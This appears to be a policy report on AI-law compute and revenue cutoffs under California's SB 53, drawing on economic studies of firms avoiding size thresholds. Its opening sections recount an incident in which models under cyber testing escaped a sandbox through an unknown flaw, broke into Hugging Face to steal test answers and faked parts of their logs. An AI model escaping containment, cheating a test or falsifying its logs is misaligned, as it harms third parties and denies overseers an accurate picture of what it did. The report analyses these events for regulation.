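On July 16, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

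Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office receives incident reports under SB 53. A spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that Snow meant the seriousness of the incident and not the size of the models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

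### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from one bodily injury to the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. It has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

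- A frontier model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.
- The way it did so demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably met the first two conditions. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions to cheat, although in July nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide it. The research group METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words,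 so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

SB 53 does not exclude an incident just because a developer was using the model internally. The statute requires the state's reporting form to ask whether internal use was involved (Counsel Stack). OpenAI still saw a gap, and in August it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. None of the changes Constantin describes concerns the compute cutoff.

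Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a different explanation in December. According to IT之家, he said that relying on the 10^26 cutoff alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. He could be right only if both of OpenAI's models fell below that figure, because otherwise at least one of them was a frontier model. OpenAI has not disclosed their training totals. But even if both models were below 10^26, a lower cutoff would probably not have been enough to make the incident reportable:

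| Change to SB 53 | If at least one model used more than 10^26 operations | If both used between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably no report | No report |
| Cutoff lowered to 10^25 | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Broader definition of an incident | Report required | No report |
| Both changes | Report required | Report required |

The definition of an incident alone therefore exempted OpenAI from reporting, whatever the size of its models. The compute cutoff may also have exempted it, but nobody has shown that it did.

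Even a required report would have told the state little, because it needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public learned more because OpenAI let in investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, though OpenAI set the terms. The investigation covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity more than a month before that period began, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

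Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control, even when nobody is harmed, and of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or poor security. They also warn against duties that begin only when a company's own risk assessment finds a risk. A company could avoid such a duty by assessing its models less carefully, or not at all.

### What California's reviews recommend

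Two state reviews could change SB 53. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency, which worked with four outside experts, published its recommendations on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them:

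- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents.
- Companies would need a verified plan for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

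None of these recommendations replaces 10^26 with another compute figure. Testing during development and broader incident reporting would directly address what went wrong at OpenAI. Baseline standards for "all AI companies" would go further. Taken literally, they would apply below any compute cutoff, even to a three-person start-up. But the summary also calls for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and lawmakers would still have to decide which models are powerful. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January.

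The other review, the Department of Technology's first annual look at the law's definitions, deals directly with the cutoffs. The department does not appear to have published it by early December, a few weeks before the deadline, and can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September 2025. An outdated cutoff will therefore stay in force until the legislature votes to change it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects that early choices about which companies to cover will shape California's approach for years.

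### Frontier models below the cutoff

Some of the models in McCandlish's disclosure of December 4 used considerably fewer than 10^26 operations, and some advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research into those algorithms, he expects models may improve faster even if training runs do not grow much. He still considers compute important, but wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

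This argument serves Anthropic's interests because it supports the company's proposal for a lower cutoff and publicizes its training efficiency. Outsiders can't check the figures, but McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors, which makes the disclosure somewhat more credible.

SB 53 covers Anthropic even if most of its models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because one larger model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the law exempts many of the company's individual models. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill in September 2025 by excluding foundation models below the compute cutoff. If Anthropic released a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not require a transparency report for it. If that model deceived Anthropic and escaped its monitoring, the incident would not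 fall into the law's fourth category, because the model would not be a "frontier model". Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering a whole company once it has trained one model above a compute cutoff, which would avoid this result.

McCandlish's disclosure seems to conflict with Sacks's statement that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train. Both could be true, because McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases and Sacks the largest models in the industry. For example, a developer could release ten models in a year, seven trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, two with 3 × 10^26 and one with 10^27. Most of its models would be below 10^26 even though its leading model matched Sacks's figure.

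Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the LessWrong discussion, thinks that several versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's second-largest type of model, probably used less than 10^26 operations. Nesov's rough estimates are about 3 × 10^26 for the larger Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for the run that Anthropic has postponed until January. If these estimates are right, Sacks's figure is about three times too high for Fable 5.0 but roughly right for the next generation. It could also be right for another company's current models.

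Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Nesov had previously guessed that one generation of Opus used 3 × 10^26 operations, and lowered the estimate after McCandlish's disclosure. One reason for the uncertainty is that chips work faster when they store numbers with fewer digits. Older chips perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform about 4.4 times as many. Someone who knows how many chips a company used and for how long, but not which format, can't tell how many operations the chips performed. A regulator that relied on outside estimates could therefore put a model on the wrong side of the cutoff.

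### The case against a lower cutoff

A lower compute cutoff would cover more dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. The think tank Third Way warns that if oversight becomes "a punitive dragnet", the government will learn more slowly and companies will build elsewhere. According to Brookings, California's high cutoffs reflect a similar concern.

How serious this objection is depends on how much compute was used to train the dangerous models and what the law requires. Suppose 100 models exceed 10^25 operations and ten of them exceed 10^26. Five of the 100 are dangerous, and only one of those five falls below 10^26. Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 would cover 90 more models, one of them dangerous. If testing cost $500,000 per model, finding that one would cost $45 million. If more efficient training put three of the five dangerous models below 10^26, the cost would be $15 million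 for each one found. McCandlish's disclosure makes the second case more plausible, but a model that advances the frontier isn't necessarily dangerous.

The objection is much weaker for incident reports. A developer with a harmless model must monitor for incidents but will rarely have anything to report. An audit, by contrast, costs money whether or not it finds anything. Lawmakers could therefore lower the cutoff for incident reports without lowering it for audits.

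When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he raised a more basic objection to judging models by size. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false reassurance, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. His first argument supports the concern that a high cutoff misses dangerous models, and his second supports the concern that a low one burdens harmless models, but neither supports a particular number. A year later he signed SB 53, which still used 10^26 but required much less of developers, so covering a harmless model by mistake would burden its developer less.

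State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because the state had several ways to invoke it. But SB 1047 also had a compute cutoff, so whether it would have applied depends on the undisclosed size of OpenAI's models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have been easier to update than SB 53 because it let the Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds from 2027 without another law.

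A fixed cutoff becomes less useful as training improves, even if no developer tries to avoid it. Nesov guesses, partly from the loss figures that Kaplan published on the day of McCandlish's disclosure, that methods introduced in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its training compute would. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a developer using those methods could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3.3 × 10^25, well below California's cutoff. A developer would adopt both improvements even without a safety law, because together they would save almost 90% of the compute. The largest new models might stay above 10^26, but models that match last year's best would no longer be covered. The regular reviews in July's version of the FRONTIER Act could only raise the cutoff, so they would not restore coverage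 of those models.

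## Evidence that firms stay small or report themselves small

A developer with better training methods can fall below a compute cutoff without trying to avoid the law. Other firms stay below a cutoff on purpose, by growing less or by reporting less. If a firm grows less, the public loses the extra output the firm would have produced. If it only underreports its size, the economy loses little, but the people the rule was meant to protect lose that protection. Economists have studied both responses under labor, tax and securities rules, and their longest debate has been about France.

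### France's 50-employee line

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and follow a slower procedure for large layoffs. In French data for 1994 to 2000, Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, found 9,916 cases of a firm with 49 employees, 4,140 with 50 and 3,097 with 51. About 34% of firms with 49 employees still had 49 the next year, compared with 17% of firms with 40 employees that still had 40.

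Economists need a model of how firms grow to estimate costs from counts like these. Two teams used similar data and got very different answers. Garicano and colleagues, whose 2.3% labor tax estimate came up earlier, included firms well above the threshold. The number of firms normally falls with size along a regular curve, but in the French tax data the curve drops at 50 employees and stays lower for much larger firms. They inferred that the cost of the rules rises with each worker a firm employs. Gourio and Roys allowed for a one-time cost, such as the time a manager spends learning the rules, and found that it explained most of the pattern.

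| | Garicano and colleagues | Gourio and Roys |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on reaching 50 employees | About a fifth of one worker's yearly pay, every year | About one worker's yearly pay, once |
| Yearly cost at 500 employees | Pay of about 10.6 workers | Pay of about 0.2 workers |
| Effect on the economy | Loss of 1.3% of GDP if wages adjust freely, 3.4% if they adjust only partly | Output per worker would rise by just under 0.3% without the rules, or by 0.02–0.03% if the number of firms also adjusts |

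The estimates are fairly close in money terms for a firm with 50 employees, but they differ by a factor of about 50 for a firm with 500. A spike below a cutoff is therefore weak evidence of what the rule costs firms far above it.

Most of the range in Garicano and colleagues' estimate comes from assumptions about how far wages can fall. If pay can fall freely, workers bear much of the cost and firms keep hiring. France's minimum wage and union agreements limit that fall, and the model predicts about 140,000 fewer jobs when wages make only 70% of the adjustment. The estimated loss of 1.3% of GDP under flexible wages also counts all compliance spending as waste. If that spending were excluded, the loss would be only 0.02% of GDP.

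Firms that have already crossed the 50-employee threshold help show whether the cost of crossing it is paid once or recurs. If it is paid once, these firms should have little reason to stop at 49 later. Gourio and Roys found 2.4 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50, but only about 1.5 times as many among firms that had once employed more than 55. Garicano and colleagues still found a clear tendency to stay at 49 among firms that had crossed within the past five years. Part of the cost is therefore probably paid once, and part probably recurs. AI laws also impose both kinds of cost, since a developer writes its first safety framework once but would pay for an Illinois audit every year.

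### Innovation near the line

A firm that wants to stay below 50 employees also has less reason to invent something that would make it grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, matched patents to 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms holding a patent rose with firm size but dipped just below 50 employees.

Firms near the threshold could differ from others for many reasons, so the researchers also tested how firms responded when demand for their products rose. For 20,640 exporting manufacturers, they recorded which products each firm had first sold to which countries, then tracked how much of those products the same countries later imported from everywhere except France. A French firm could hardly have caused changes in those imports. In one version of the test, a 10% larger market raised patenting by about 1.4% at most firms.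 At firms with 45 to 49 employees, the estimates imply that patenting fell by about 3.7%, although that figure is imprecise.

The effect was confined to incremental patents. Firms near the 50-employee line were no less likely to produce radical inventions, possibly because a big success would take them so far past it that the extra duties would hardly matter. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules cut innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

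### The missing spike in payroll records

All three studies relied mainly on the employee counts firms reported on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked those counts against social security records, in which employers list every worker with the dates and hours of each job. When they used these records to recalculate each firm's headcount by the tax form's definition, the average number of employees at the end of each quarter, the spike at 49 disappeared.

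Many firms get their headcount slightly wrong, even far from the threshold. But the share that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% around 50 employees. Firms with 50, 51 or 52 employees were especially likely to declare exactly 49. The pattern continued, more weakly, past 70 employees. Careless counting would not produce it, and firms that declared too many employees showed nothing similar.

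Firms risked almost nothing by declaring a false headcount, because their taxes generally did not depend on it and tax inspectors had no reason to check. The false figure was useful because declared size was public. A union looking for firms that should have a works council could look it up, but could not see the payroll records needed to calculate the legal size. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when declared size passed 49. It hardly changed when the rebuilt measure of full-time workers, the one closest to the legal test, passed the same point. More than half the firms with around 70 full-time workers had no works council election on record.

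The legal definition was also hard to apply. In one dispute over profit-sharing, the staff's auditor counted 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the staff auditor's figures in 2017.

Under-reporting does not seem to have slowed firms' growth. Firms that declared 49 employees added about as many workers the following year as those that declared 50 or more. They also earned more profit per employee, about €6,400 compared with €5,300 for firms just above the threshold. For a firm of 50, the difference is roughly €55,000. Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of it to works councils and profit-sharing. Much of that money was a transfer from owners to employees rather than a loss to the country.

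Aghion and colleagues replied that errors in the social security data could be hiding a real spike, because up to 18% of the figures for hours are estimates and the records leave out agency workers. This is a fair criticism of any measure based on hours, but it does not affect the headcount comparison, which uses only the dates on which people were employed. They also argued that their results depend on differences between small and large firms, not on the exact number of firms with 49 workers. In an extended version of the French model that lets firms cheat, the estimated cost per worker stays the same. But that version assumes that the largest firms are always caught, and all these cost estimates assume that firms above the line obey the rules, although the missing works councils suggest that many do not.

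Some evidence still suggests that firms really change their behavior. Garicano and colleagues found that employees worked about 3.6% more hours a year just below the threshold, and that firms there invested more per worker, perhaps to produce more without hiring. The innovation results are harder to interpret. Some firms listed with 45 to 49 employees actually had more than 50, and *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) reports that firms that under-reported performed worse economically. That could explain part of the dip in patents, though it is less clear why such firms would respond so differently to new demand.

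False reporting probably accounts for much of the spike, and the larger estimates of what the French rules cost are doubtful. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the government use the payroll data it already has to check which firms are covered.

### Cutoffs in revenue and market value

Monetary cutoffs most resemble California's $500 million test, and studies of them find both that firms stay small and that firms report themselves small. British firms had to register for value-added tax once their yearly sales passed a threshold that rose from £58,000 to £81,000 between 2004 and 2014. Liu, Lockwood, Almunia and Tam linked VAT and corporation tax records for those years in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021). Firms bunched below the threshold, yet almost half of those below it had registered voluntarily. Firms that sold to consumers were more likely to bunch, because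 their customers could not reclaim the tax. Firms that sold to other businesses or bought many taxed supplies were more likely to register voluntarily.

Liu, Lockwood and Tam later found that firms' sales growth slowed by about one percentage point a year as they approached the threshold, and that growth in their costs slowed as well. A firm that was only hiding sales would still have had to buy its supplies, so the researchers concluded that most of the slowdown was probably real.

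Spain's large-taxpayer unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue, which gives firms a reason to hide sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, in *Under the Radar* (2018), found that firms bunched below €6 million to avoid the closer inspection. The response was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, where inspectors with more time and staff can find more. The firms with the most to hide then have the strongest reason to stay below the line. An AI safety audit could create a similar incentive for a developer with weak safeguards.

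The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and have an auditor examine them. Regulators repeatedly delayed these duties for companies with a public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, below $75 million. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies near this threshold invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. Some also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, released more bad news and reported lower earnings. Cutting investment makes a company smaller, while moving shares from outsiders to insiders lowers its float without changing the business.

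*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but the costs were large enough to reduce the market value of small companies overall. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) studies bunching at several such thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012. It estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost a typical listed company about 4% of its market value in total, but concludes that these rules explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of American listed companies.

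### How small delays add up

Most of these studies examine firms close to a cutoff. In a working paper published in August 2026, Jysmä and colleagues argue that this approach misses most of the effect, because a firm held back one year starts the next year smaller.

Jysmä and colleagues studied the Finnish payroll tax described earlier. Firms that claimed more than €50,500 a year in depreciation, the tax deduction for wear on equipment and buildings, paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. Using records of all Finnish firms, they compared the growth of firms just below the threshold with that of smaller firms. They estimated that about 18% of the firms that would otherwise have crossed the threshold in a given year stayed below it. From this figure and data for 2005 to 2007, they calculated how many firms of each size there would have been without the threshold. Finland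 abolished the higher rate soon after 2007, and the actual numbers for 2011 to 2013 were close to the prediction.

Jysmä and colleagues also estimate that the tax had reduced employment, capital and value added by about 10% at the firms it affected. The usual method, which compares the averages for firms above and below the line before and after the tax ended, shows almost no effect because smaller firms that grow past the line pull down the average above it. Suppose 80 firms above the line have 20 employees each. After the tax ends, they grow to 22, and 20 smaller firms cross the line by growing from 10 employees to 12. Every firm has grown, but the average above the line is still 20. Their estimate corrects for these newcomers.

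The correction assumes that the firms held back were otherwise like the average firm below the line. Firms about to cross were probably larger than average, in which case the true effect is smaller than 10%. Some of the growth may also have come from cheaper labor after the tax cut. Neither problem affects the estimate of how many firms were missing above the line, which is fairly convincing because it closely matches the later data.

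Most of the Finnish response appears to have been a real change in behavior. The same pattern showed up in the depreciation figures in firms' financial accounts, which outside auditors check for almost all the firms in the study. Jysmä and colleagues found no sign that splitting firms, renting equipment or outsourcing work could explain it. In France, by contrast, hardly anyone checked the declared headcount, and many firms misstated it. The two countries differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that firms are more likely to misreport a number when nobody checks it and to change their behavior when someone does.

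### What carries over to AI

The percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to AI developers. The average firm in the Finnish comparison had about five employees and €800,000 in revenue. A company near California's upper cutoff has several hundred times as much revenue and may be doubling or tripling in size every year. Askenazy and colleagues suspect that some French managers avoided the rules because they personally disliked the paperwork or did not want to share authority with staff. An AI developer's chief executive would have trouble persuading investors to give up a year of growth for such reasons.

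The compounding effect also takes years to build up. In the simple model given earlier, the share of large firms eventually falls by about six percentage points, but it falls by only one point in the first year and takes between three and four years to fall halfway. Unlike a Finnish machine shop, a developer that triples its revenue annually could also make up for a short delay within weeks.

The lesson about checking is more likely to carry over to AI. Revenue is like the Finnish depreciation figure, because companies already prepare accounts and auditors often examine them. Training compute is more like the French headcount, because the developer calculates it, its definition is open to argument, and outsiders rarely have the records to check it. Compute is harder to check in one respect, because French firms had to declare a number and developers usually keep theirs secret. A developer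 just above 10^26 operations could say nothing and leave regulators to assume that its model was exempt.

A large training run is harder to hide than a fiftieth employee because many engineers work on it and a cloud company may have billing records. Misreporting should be uncommon if regulators can see those records. If they can't, developers are more likely to dispute what counts as training than to build smaller models or grow more slowly.

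### Data that would settle the question

Because there are so few frontier developers, researchers would have to study individual training runs. They would need three figures for each: the compute the developer planned before it knew about the rule, the compute its chips actually performed, and the total it gave the regulator. Suppose the cutoff is 10^26 operations:

| Planned | Performed | Reported | Likely explanation |
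|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.98 × 10^26 | 0.98 × 10^26 | A smaller run |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.98 × 10^26, with the rest classed as data preparation | A change in what counts |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.98 × 10^26, with no account of the rest | A false report |
| 0.98 × 10^26 | 0.98 × 10^26 | 0.98 × 10^26 | No response to the rule |

A run could also be smaller than planned for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as a better training method or a shortage of chips. If the resulting model's test scores match those expected of the planned one, a better method is probably the reason. If developers shrank runs planned well below or well above the cutoff by just as much, the rule was probably not the cause.

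For revenue, the most useful data would be monthly sales and the start dates of large contracts. A developer avoiding the cutoff should have unusually weak sales in December and unusually strong sales in January, but only in years when its total would otherwise be slightly above $500 million. An early test will come in Illinois, where yearly audits begin in 2028 for developers whose 2027 revenue exceeded the cutoff. December 2027 is therefore the first month in which a developer could avoid an audit by delaying a sale.

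## Evidence on mergers, exit and market share

A company that expects to cross a regulatory threshold anyway can buy a rival to move well above it and spread the cost of compliance over a larger business. Some American banks did this after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which imposed stricter rules on banks at $10 billion in assets and again at $50 billion. Rules can also concentrate a market in other ways. Smaller competitors may lose customers or close because they struggle to comply, and large companies may buy rivals in deals that they don't have to report. The best evidence on lost customers and closures comes from European privacy law, and the best evidence on unreported deals comes from American merger law.

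### Banks that slowed down and then jumped

Under Dodd-Frank, a bank that passed $10 billion in assets had to run stress tests, which estimate how it would cope in a crisis, and came under the supervision of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Above $50 billion, it also faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and stress tests by the Federal Reserve. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, found that among banks close to $10 billion, the share just below the threshold rose from 48% before the law to about three-quarters afterward. It found no systematic evidence of banks staying just below the higher thresholds.

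Banks just below the cutoffs also changed how they did business. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) reports that these banks' assets and loans grew more slowly than those of other banks, and that they charged higher interest on commercial loans.

For most banks, the slowdown was temporary. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, compared banks near $10 billion with others of broadly similar size, before and after the law. Banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly, bought fewer securities and earned less on their assets. They then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by acquiring other banks, and the banks they bought were larger and riskier than before. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three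 were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton that much of the cost of the new duties is fixed, so a bank can reduce the burden by spreading it over more assets. Suppose the duties cost $5 million a year. A bank with $10 billion in assets that earns 1% on them would lose 5% of its $100 million profit. If it bought an equally profitable bank half its size, the same $5 million would be 3.3% of the combined $150 million profit. Banks near the $10 billion threshold were willing to pay for this advantage. *Bright Lines* (Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew, 2018) found that they paid more for acquisitions than similar banks had before Dodd-Frank. Bank Director's *Blowing the Lid off of M&A* counted 17 banks that passed $10 billion with one relatively large deal and 13 that did so with a series of smaller ones.

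A longer record shows how much of the growth came from mergers. Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in mid-2010:

| Size at the end of 2024 | Banks | Median growth a year | Median growth a year, adjusted for mergers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still below $10 billion | Most | 4.9% | 4.3% |
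| $10 billion to $50 billion | 57 | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| Above $50 billion | 4 | 17% | About 7% |

A bank that started with $5 billion would have grown to almost $20 billion at 9.9% a year, but only to $9.6 billion at 4.6%, which is still below the threshold.

These figures don't prove that the cutoff caused the mergers, because the table sorts banks by how much they grew, and banks that want to grow buy rivals under any rules. Ballew and colleagues' comparison of periods before and after the law deals with this problem better, though not completely. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Their data also included only 25 acquisitions by banks around $50 billion, too few for a similar test at that size.

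The two teams also disagree about whether borrowers suffered. Bouwman and colleagues' finding on interest rates comes from syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to large borrowers. Ballew and colleagues found no change in banks' total interest income, their rates on small construction loans, or their lending to small businesses. If Ballew and colleagues are right, banks waiting below the threshold mostly held back their own investments, and their customers lost little.

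The cutoff also did not set off a general wave of bank mergers. Marsh and Jacobs count about 440 mergers in 2000, around 200 a year between 2012 and 2020, and only 70 in 2024. Mid-sized banks gained the most from mergers, which added between 1.5 and 3 percentage points to their yearly growth, compared with about 0.2 points for the median giant bank. The industry consolidated into fewer and larger regional banks, but this did not entrench the very largest banks.

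### What happened when Congress raised the line

In 2018 Congress raised the main cutoff for large banks from $50 billion to $100 billion (Banes, De Ghenghi et al., 2019, *Visual Memorandum*). Regulators then applied the stricter rules in steps by bank size, with further duties beginning at $250 billion and $700 billion, while the $10 billion cutoff stayed in place. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 2026) compares the sizes of banks before and after the new rules took effect in 2020. It reports that under the old rules, about 75% of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. After the change, the clustering below $50 billion eased, and banks crossed that line about twice as often.

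Under the new thresholds, banks that had been spread fairly evenly between $80 billion and $120 billion in assets began to cluster around $90 billion, and a weaker cluster formed below $250 billion. This fits how the rules tighten with size, since a bank that passes $100 billion faces federal stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time, while one that passes $250 billion mostly faces stricter versions of rules it already follows. In early 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted six regional banks just below $100 billion and five within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold.

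Five banks still passed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four passed $250 billion, compared with two. These numbers are too small to show much, and they are harder to interpret because government payments to households during the pandemic swelled deposits and inflation made every bank larger in dollars. Neither explains why banks would gather just below the new thresholds, so the bunching is more convincing evidence than these counts.

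The cost that led banks to slow their growth near $50 billion may have been surprisingly small. The Cleveland Fed cites an estimate by Alvero, Ando and Xiao that Dodd-Frank cost a bank just above $50 billion in assets about $4 million a year, only $1 million of it from the duties that began at $50 billion. For a bank that earns 1% on its assets, $4 million is less than 1% of yearly profit. A bank can slow its growth at little expense by letting a few deposits go, so even a minor cost may be worth avoiding for a while.

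Opponents of the 2018 law, which raised the threshold, thought that the added risk to the financial system would outweigh the savings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2019). Silicon Valley Bank, which had grown to more than $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve said in its own review that the looser rules had hampered its supervisors. ICLE's *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* instead treats that year's bank failures as evidence that asset size is only a rough guide to risk.

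### Mergers too small to report

Since 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required American companies to notify the antitrust agencies of large mergers and wait before completing them. Smaller mergers are still illegal if they harm competition, but companies do not have to report them. In 2000, Congress raised the reporting threshold from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million, starting in February 2001. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) uses this sudden change to study how companies behave when they no longer have to report a merger.

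Most deals between $15 million and $50 million became exempt from reporting in 2001. According to Wollmann's online appendix, companies filed an average of 1,732 notices a year for such deals before the change and five a year afterward. Investigations of these deals fell from 160 a year to 12. Investigations of deals above $50 million, which companies still had to report, fell only from 286 to 250.

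Mergers became less common among both newly exempt and larger deals after the boom of the late 1990s, so a simple before-and-after count would be misleading. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to reduce competition, with all others. Same-industry mergers rose sharply relative to the rest among newly exempt deals, but not among larger ones. This amounted to about 324 extra same-industry mergers a year, or about 240 in checks that left out either the biggest deals or the software industry. Companies had apparently been avoiding some mergers because they expected the government to object.

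Bunching just below $50 million is hard to test for because people like to agree on round prices, whatever the law requires. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only ten between $50.15 million and $50.25 million. Lawmakers like round numbers too, so an AI company reporting almost exactly $500 million in revenue would not by itself show that the company was trying to avoid a threshold.

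Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher cutoff led to more mergers but not that the mergers did harm. Wollmann used broad industry codes, and two companies with the same code may not compete at all. Stapp cites a study of 80 cartel indictments. In 52 of them, the coded industry was at least 100 times as large as the market the cartel affected. The government also blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after, too few to tell whether it would have stopped the extra ones. Wollmann had acknowledged not weighing the harm from consolidation against the savings from fewer reports.

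*How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study by Wollmann, supplies much of the missing evidence for one industry, dialysis. Patients need dialysis several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so two clinics in the same town clearly compete. The study examined about 4,000 changes in clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report about half of them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) forced a sale in nearly 90% of cases where a reported deal would have left a town with hardly any competition, but almost never did so when an equally harmful deal was exempt from reporting. After exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and hospitalizations rose.

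Wollmann estimates that reviewing every dialysis merger would have brought benefits of $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million. The estimate excludes companies' filing costs, but these are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits. It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. Medicare sets most dialysis prices, and clinics compete only with others nearby, whereas an AI developer can sell worldwide.

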